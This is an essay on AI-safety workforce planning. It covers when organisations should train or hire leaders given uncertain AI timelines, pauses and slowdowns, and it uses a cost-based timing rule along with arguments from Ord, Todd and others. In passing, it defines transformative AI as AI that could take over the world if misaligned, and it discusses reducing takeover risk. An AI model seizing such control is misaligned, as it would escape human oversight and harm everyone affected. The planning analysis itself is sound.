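The effect of a pause on demand depends on when it happens. A one-year pause before the shift date would delay the need by a year, so that it ran from year two to year five instead of from year one to year four. A one-year pause after the shift date would extend the need from three years to four. Organisations could also keep learning to use existing models during a pause, so some might still reach their shift date while the end date moved later.

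Pacing also creates work for leaders straight away. Amodei's proposal includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Someone has to run these, whatever AI can do by then. A slowdown caused by regulation could therefore increase demand sooner than an equally long one caused by a chip shortage.

### A later but larger need

The table compares the cases for an organisation that needs four additional leaders throughout the period. A leader-year is one leader working for one year.

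| Case | Shift date (years away) | End date (years away) | Leader-years needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| All progress at two-thirds of the pace | 1.5 | 6 | 18 |
| Only messy work at two-thirds of the pace | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Organisation reaches its shift date a year late | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| One-year pause before the shift date | 2 | 5 | 12 |
| One-year pause after the shift date | 1 | 5 | 16 |

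In the second row, slower progress delays the need for leaders but increases the total by half. Four years from now, the organisation would have needed 12 leader-years under the original forecast but only 10 under the slower one. The slower case catches up only after four and a half years, so a funder who plans three years ahead would see the delay but not the increase.

### When a delay reduces the need

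The total grows only if the organisation can keep paying for four leaders. If slower progress makes donors lose interest and they pay for only two, the 18 leader-years fall to 9, fewer than under the original forecast. In general, if funding each year falls to a fraction f of what it was, the total changes by a factor of

f / p

When progress slows to two-thirds of the expected pace, the organisation can lose up to a third of its annual funding without reducing the total number of leader-years. A donor who spreads a fixed sum over the longer period would cut annual spending by exactly a third and pay for the same 12 leader-years.

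AI safety is particularly exposed to this risk because some of the money philanthropists hope to spend may come from shares in AI companies. If investors concluded that AI was progressing more slowly than expected, those shares could lose much of their value just when the field had more years of work ahead. Pacing might also hurt share prices, but legal requirements for audits would preserve some of the demand.

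Slower progress could also reduce the number of leaders needed each year. Suppose the field has to finish a fixed set of safety projects before AI can direct research. With six years instead of four, it could do more of them one after another rather than all at once, and would need fewer people directing them at any moment.

The remaining danger is a delay followed by rapid progress. The two-thirds calculation assumes a steady pace, but AI that speeds up AI research could make the later steps much faster than the earlier ones. In February, Kokotajlo expected about a year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. If the shift date slipped from one year away to three and the end date came nine months after it, the organisation would need its four leaders for only 3 leader-years in total, even though it had two extra years to find them.

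## How to choose when to prepare under uncertainty

Under the fourth premise, an organisation must begin preparing at least one lead time before its shift date. It has to pick a month to start even though nobody knows that date and forecasts of it change quickly. In spring 2026, the AI Futures Project moved its median forecasts by about a year and a half in a single quarter.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, thinks companies usually make this kind of choice badly. He told Knowledge at Wharton that when a company forecasts a need for 100 new engineers, nobody asks how accurate the forecast is, though it is almost always wrong. The company should work out whether having too many engineers would cost more than having too few, and err on the less expensive side.

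### The cost rule

Suppose a safety organisation wants one more leader. If the leader is ready before the shift, each month of waiting costs the organisation e, the leader's pay and other expenses minus the value of any useful work they do in the meantime. If the leader is ready after the shift, each month of delay loses the organisation l, the value of the work that AI could have done with someone to direct it. Let F be the probability that the shift comes before the leader is ready.

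Now suppose the organisation puts off the leader's readiness by one month. If the shift still hasn't come, it saves e. If the shift has already come, it loses another l. Waiting is worthwhile as long as

(1 − F) × e > F × l

The later the date, the higher F is, so the expected saving shrinks and the expected loss grows. The best date is the one at which they are equal:

F = e / (e + l)

Operations researchers use the same rule to decide how many newspapers a seller should order before knowing how many people will want one.

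Suppose, purely for illustration, that a leader costs $25,000 a month and, before the shift, does useful work worth $10,000 a month, so e is $15,000. If l is $60,000, being late costs four times as much as being early, and F is 15/75, or 20%. Suppose also that the organisation puts the chance of the shift at 20% by mid-2028 and 50% by the end of 2030. It should then have its leader ready by mid-2028, which means starting at the end of 2026 if the lead time is 18 months.

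The organisation then hears that AI is progressing more slowly. It moves its median by two years, to the end of 2032, but its 20% point by only six months, to the end of 2028.

| Forecast | Cost of lateness | F | Be ready by | Start by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Four times earliness | 20% | Mid-2028 | End of 2026 |
| Original | Same as earliness | 50% | End of 2030 | Mid-2029 |
| Slower | Four times earliness | 20% | End of 2028 | Mid-2027 |
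| Slower | Same as earliness | 50% | End of 2032 | Mid-2031 |

When preparing too late is a worse mistake than preparing too early, the date to start depends on the early part of the forecast rather than the median. Here the right delay is six months, although many organisations would be tempted to wait two years if they read that the median had moved by that much.

When slower progress pushes a forecast back, the early part will often move less than the median. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project told a reader that if AI seemed further away, their uncertainty might spread over more years at the late end. Even if slower progress made the wait until each date in the forecast 50% longer, counting from the end of 2026, the median would move by two years and the 20% point by only nine months.

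But the early part of a forecast can also change on its own. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) lowered its estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research before 2028. It also described a reasonable case that the year's results should raise the chance of this happening by 2033, but concluded that other evidence outweighed that case. An organisation should therefore ask forecasters directly about early dates rather than guess them from the median.

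The harm from being late or early matters as much as the forecast. If being late were only twice as bad as being early, F would be 33%. Assuming the probability rises evenly between mid-2028 and the end of 2030, the leader would have to be ready around August 2029, and the start would move to early 2028. That is a change of more than a year with no new information about AI. Nobody has measured the harm from being late or early in AI safety.

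### Useful leaders, quick hires and changing needs

Having a leader early costs little if they can do useful work before the shift. If the leader in the example did $22,000 worth of work per month before the shift, e would fall to $3,000 and F to just under 5%. At $25,000 or more, having the leader early would cost nothing, and the organisation should start immediately whatever it believes about AI. Many organisations may be in this position with senior operations staff, whom they already have trouble finding.

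Preparing a leader too early costs an employer more than the leader's salary. Cappelli compares a "deep bench" of talent to a warehouse full of unsold goods, except that the talent has to be paid and can leave. Ambitious people who are told to wait for an opportunity will leave, and the employer loses what it spent on training them. An organisation that trained a director of audits before any law required audits would run this risk.

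On some forecasts, the date to start preparing has already passed. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to be able to replace a company's researchers in 2027, and the shift should come before that. An organisation with a 20% point of mid-2027 and a lead time of 18 months would have needed to start at the end of 2025. It could still recruit an experienced manager, which might take 5 to 17 months, instead of training a junior for about four years. It would probably pay more, and it might take the manager from another safety organisation.

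Quick recruitment also weakens the case for preparing early at all. If an organisation can start looking when the shift arrives and have someone effective L months later, a leader who is already in place saves it at most L months of lateness. In the example, if the shift hasn't come by mid-2028, the chance of its coming in any given month until the end of 2030 is about 1.55%. Keeping a leader ready for another month is then worthwhile only if

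0.0155 × L × $60,000 > $15,000

which means an L of more than about 16 months. With a lead time of 18 months, keeping someone ready only just pays. If the organisation could recruit within a year, it would do better to wait.

Similarly, Cappelli recommends that companies underestimate their needs and fill any gap by hiring from outside, according to HR Exchange Network's *Talent on Demand*. This works less well if many safety organisations reach their shift dates at the same time and compete for the same few people, because hiring could then take much longer than it does now.

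The end date sets a similar limit. If AI learned to direct the work nine months after the shift, having a leader ready in advance could avoid at most nine months of delay, which isn't enough to justify these costs. So the fourth premise is strong for leaders who take a long time to find and would be needed for years, and for anyone who is already useful. It is weak for people an organisation could hire quickly.

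The kind of leader an organisation needs may also change. If AI keeps teams small, someone trained to manage forty people may instead have to check the work of AI agents. Suppose the leader has only an even chance of suiting the job after the shift. Being ready then prevents half as much loss on average, so l falls to $30,000, F rises to 33%, and the start moves to early 2028. Corporate Research Forum's *Talent on Demand Summary* (2015) likewise warns that training people internally becomes riskier and more expensive as the forecast becomes less certain. An organisation could teach general skills early, such as setting priorities and judging evidence, and leave specialised training until later.

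### Ord on early and late work

*The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), by the philosopher Toby Ord, compares the reasons for working on a distant danger early with the reasons for waiting. The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade on one way of making AI safe, then discover that another approach mattered more or that others would have done the work anyway.

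Early work has the advantage when it changes the direction of a whole effort, gives people lasting skills or brings in more people. Ord thought an hour of early movement building could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Starting early also helps when stages of the work must be done in order, like building the storeys of a skyscraper. Ord was least certain about this reason, because examples from business suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

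Preparing leaders has most of the advantages of early work. Management skills last, a good manager lets an organisation take on more people, and someone usually has to manage three people before managing thirty. These skills also have many uses, so uncertainty about future needs is less of a problem than it is for research on a particular technique.

But Ord was writing when the median expert in one survey expected human-level AI in 2040, and he recommended building capacity for a decade before focusing more on specific research. That decade has now passed. If the shift could come in 2028, training has far less time to produce results, and we can't assume that Ord's suggestion that work on growth could be ten times as valuable still holds.

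Ord returned to the subject in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), which gives 2038 as Ord's median date for transformative AI, meaning AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and would double the rate of scientific and technological progress. Ord's 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years. Ord warns against two common responses to such wide uncertainty. One is to pick the most convenient date in the range, and the other is to wait for certainty, which probably won't come until there is only time for a hasty reaction. Ord recommends hedging instead, by giving early dates somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify. The cost rule does this whenever preparing too late is worse than preparing too early.

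Ord also gives the example of a book that takes about five years to have a real effect. Ord sees about a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the value it would otherwise have. In the leader example, the same 20% chance was enough reason to start now. The book example does not contradict this, because its author is deciding whether to do a project at all, while the organisation is deciding when to have someone ready. A four-year training programme could likewise be worth running even if it might finish too late, but that is no reason to delay its start.

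In Ord's forecast, the probability of transformative AI reaches 20% around 2031, so an organisation with an 18-month lead time could start preparing in 2029. The right date would be somewhat earlier, because AI will probably take over execution work before it transforms the world.

### Todd's scenarios and career stage

In a May 2026 interview for 80,000 Hours, its cofounder Benjamin Todd described three ways AI might develop. In the fastest, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and AI that can do most kinds of work follows between 2028 and 2030. In the middle one, shortages and delays push automated research into the early 2030s. In the slowest, computing power becomes too expensive to keep adding, and progress stalls, potentially for decades.

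Todd's advice depends on career stage. Established professionals can't improve their position much by waiting, so they can concentrate on the fastest scenario. Younger people should usually give more weight to the middle scenario. A student may not have graduated by 2029, but someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate.

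As the years pass, a person becomes more able to help, but each person's help matters less because more people are working on the problem. Impact depends on ability multiplied by how much the help matters, so it peaks when ability is rising by about the same proportion as the value of help is falling. Todd says the best year to aim for is where the curves for ability and the value of help cross, which is a useful image but not quite the right calculation, because the two curves measure different things.

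Suppose a given amount of help becomes 20% less valuable each year, and a junior's ability grows by 40% in the first year, 30% in the second and 20% in the third. The junior's impact rises by 12% in the first year (1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12) and 4% in the second, then falls by 4% in the third, so the best time to aim for is two years away. An experienced executive whose ability grows by only 5% a year would lose 16% of their impact by waiting one year. Both would also need to weight each year by how likely it is to be the one that matters.

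An organisation can apply this advice by recruiting experienced people in case the shift comes early while training juniors in case it comes late.

### Planning for the worlds where work counts most

Some people go further and argue that everyone in AI safety should plan for AI to advance quickly, even if that isn't the most likely outcome, because their work would matter most if it did. They reason that fewer people would have had time to join the field, and that it is easier to prepare for today's companies and techniques than for those of 2040.

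Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* shows how much this argument can change a decision. Its example is a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027 and then makes someone 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the degree would make no difference, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effectiveness equals seven years without the degree.

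The essay then replaces the single date with rough estimates that it attributes to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. In these estimates, 15% of the important decisions about AI happen before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and the rest later. A student misses the first 15 points, but the 45 points from 2029 to 2036 count 1.4 times as much, for a score of 63. Someone who starts work immediately scores 60, so the degree is slightly better. Finally, the essay assumes that work before 2029 counts three times as much as work in the following eight years, which raises the score for starting immediately to 90 and leaves the student's at 63.

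The threefold figure comes from a survey that asked a slightly different question, and the essay says the figure may be totally wrong. But a much smaller figure would also reverse the answer, since the two choices are equal when early work counts only 1.2 times as much. Nobody can estimate such a number accurately enough to know whether it is above or below 1.2.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, argues against always planning for fast progress. If AI arrives later, the field has more time to grow and to understand the problem. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, which over eight years would make it roughly two to six times as large. The note also estimates that if AI doesn't take over, the future would be 30% to 50% more valuable with automated AI research arriving by 2035 than by 2027. Cutting the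 risk of a takeover by 1 percentage point in the later case might therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.5 points in the earlier one.

According to the note, experienced researchers and policymakers who can act immediately plausibly meet this condition. Funders probably don't, because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively until new organisations exist and new staff have learned their jobs. Established leaders should therefore probably take up posts soon, while funders of training programmes have more reason to plan for the 2030s.

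In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney tentatively suggests planning for the 30th percentile of one's forecast, partly because switching from a short plan to a long one is easier than the reverse. Under the cost rule, the 30th percentile is right when being late is about 2.3 times as bad as being early. Delaney calls the suggestion very simplistic and thinks people in AI companies should plan for earlier dates than high-school students.

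The cost rule can account for these arguments through l, the cost of a month of lateness. If that cost were three times as high in an early shift, l would be $180,000 and F would fall from 20% to about 8%. But an organisation may already have set l high because it was imagining an early and dangerous shift, in which case tripling it would count the same urgency twice.

### If the forecast is wrong

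The rule depends on the probability of early dates, which is especially hard to estimate. The AI Futures Project's forecasters already knew in August that their models could be overconfident. Lifland and colleagues write that Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, thought a 70% chance of fully automated coding by January 2030 was too high and used 60% instead. METR's report on Anthropic then surprised them in the other direction.

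Distrust of forecasters is therefore not a reason to wait. In the example, the 20% point falls 30 months before the median. If the organisation made its forecast 50% wider around the same median, the 20% point would move to early 2027, and it should have started preparing in autumn 2025.

Accounting for a possible AI slowdown does favour later dates. The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, but an organisation has to plan for the possibility that someone will. If a forecast gives the shift a 25% chance by mid-2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent it, the overall chance is 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%.

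Another objection is that if every organisation prepares for its 20% point, nobody will do the work that takes ten years. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of an interview with Wiblin, Ord says that the risk of AI getting there sooner might cut the value of a five-year project by a fifth, or even by half. The project would still be worth doing if it would otherwise achieve ten times as much as the alternative. Ord wants different people to specialise in different periods, and suspects that the AI safety community may already be betting on early AI rather than hedging against it.

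An organisation that needs several leaders can hedge in the same way, by having them ready at different times. Compared with having a leader ready too early, having none after the shift might be nine times as bad, lacking a second four times as bad, and lacking a third equally bad. The organisation should then have the first leader ready at the 10% point, the second by mid-2028 and the third by the end of 2030.

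Anyone who follows the rule at 20% should also expect the leader to be ready too early four times out of five. Donors may see someone waiting for work and conclude that the organisation made a mistake. Ord points out that feeling like a "chump" is different from having made a bad decision, but also worries that people who name a date for transformative AI will lose credibility when the year passes without incident. An organisation can reduce this risk by telling its donors from the start that it will probably be early.

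### Signs that should move the date

| Sign | Start | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI does most of the organisation's coding and analysis without needing repair | Earlier | Execution work is becoming cheap |
| Finished AI work waits longer for senior staff to check it | Earlier | Directing work is becoming the tightest constraint |
| Searches for leaders take longer | Earlier | The lead time has grown |
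| A law requires outside audits | Earlier | Someone has to direct the audits whatever AI can do |
| AI reviewers find nearly all the serious errors that senior staff find | Later | Each leader can direct more projects |
| Chips or access to models become too expensive | Later | The organisation can't afford enough AI labour to need more direction |
| Companies agree to a pause before the shift | Later | Execution work stays expensive for longer |
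| AI chooses research questions as well as senior staff do | Now, or not at all | The end date is near, so slow training won't pay off |
| Forecasters move their median but not their early dates | No change | The 20% point is where it was |

A growing queue of unchecked work is the most direct sign that the shift has arrived, but it may come too late for an organisation with an 18-month lead time. Regularly testing AI models on execution work gives more warning. The organisation could keep ten finished projects that no AI developer has seen, give the same tasks to the newest model every three months, and ask a senior researcher to grade the results without knowing whether a person or the model produced them. It should decide beforehand what score would make it act, because people who have already made up their minds can explain away almost any result.

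Outside evidence is harder to interpret. METR's finding that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as before is a reason to start preparing earlier. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and the finding concerns capabilities research.

Early evidence also suggests that the end date may be approaching. Lifland and colleagues report that Claude Opus 5 matched expert humans in research taste in preliminary results from P-Zero Research, though only on tasks with checkable answers. A similar result on open-ended safety research would be a good reason not to start any more four-year training programmes for research directors. It would matter much less for people whose authority comes from law or relationships.

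### Steps an organisation can reverse

An organisation can prepare in stages. It can define the role, talk to possible candidates and let a researcher spend a day a week directing several AI-run projects. If the researcher misses too many errors, or the need doesn't appear, the researcher can return to their old job full-time. Cappelli describes companies that let staff volunteer for this kind of experience while they keep doing their regular work, at almost no cost to the employer.

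Cappelli also recommends staggering recruitment. A company that takes on 50 graduates every June could hire half of them later in the year. It would need half as many training places at once, and could adjust the size of the second group if the company's needs changed. Similarly, a safety organisation that expected to need four leaders could recruit two now and decide about the others in six months.

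Leaders who are ready too early could work elsewhere for a while. During the technology downturn of 2001, Cisco paid employees a third of their salary while they worked at nonprofits, hoping to bring them back when demand recovered. A safety organisation could lend a leader to another group on the understanding that it could recall them. Cappelli favours pooling staff across a company's divisions because one division's surplus can fill another's shortage. In AI safety, sharing leaders would help most between organisations that need them at different times, such as a testing group and a group that lobbies legislators, and would help less if better coding agents made every technical group short of leaders in the same month.

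Funders can also run small pilots. *The AI Labor Debate* (Tawil, 2026) recommends that governments test training programmes and collect better data on jobs now, because both would be useful whichever forecast of AI's effect on employment is right. A funder could train ten research managers, record how long each took to become effective, and use the results to decide whether to train a hundred.

Other steps, such as closing the field's training programmes for juniors, are much harder to undo. Founding a new organisation or signing a long contract with an executive also commits money before anyone knows whether the need will last, so these steps require stronger evidence.

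In the original example, the organisation starts at the end of 2026, and news of slower progress moves its start to mid-2027. If it has spent those six months defining the role and trying out two of its own researchers, it has lost almost nothing and may have shortened its lead time. But if it signed a three-year contract in the first month, it will pay for six extra months of waiting.
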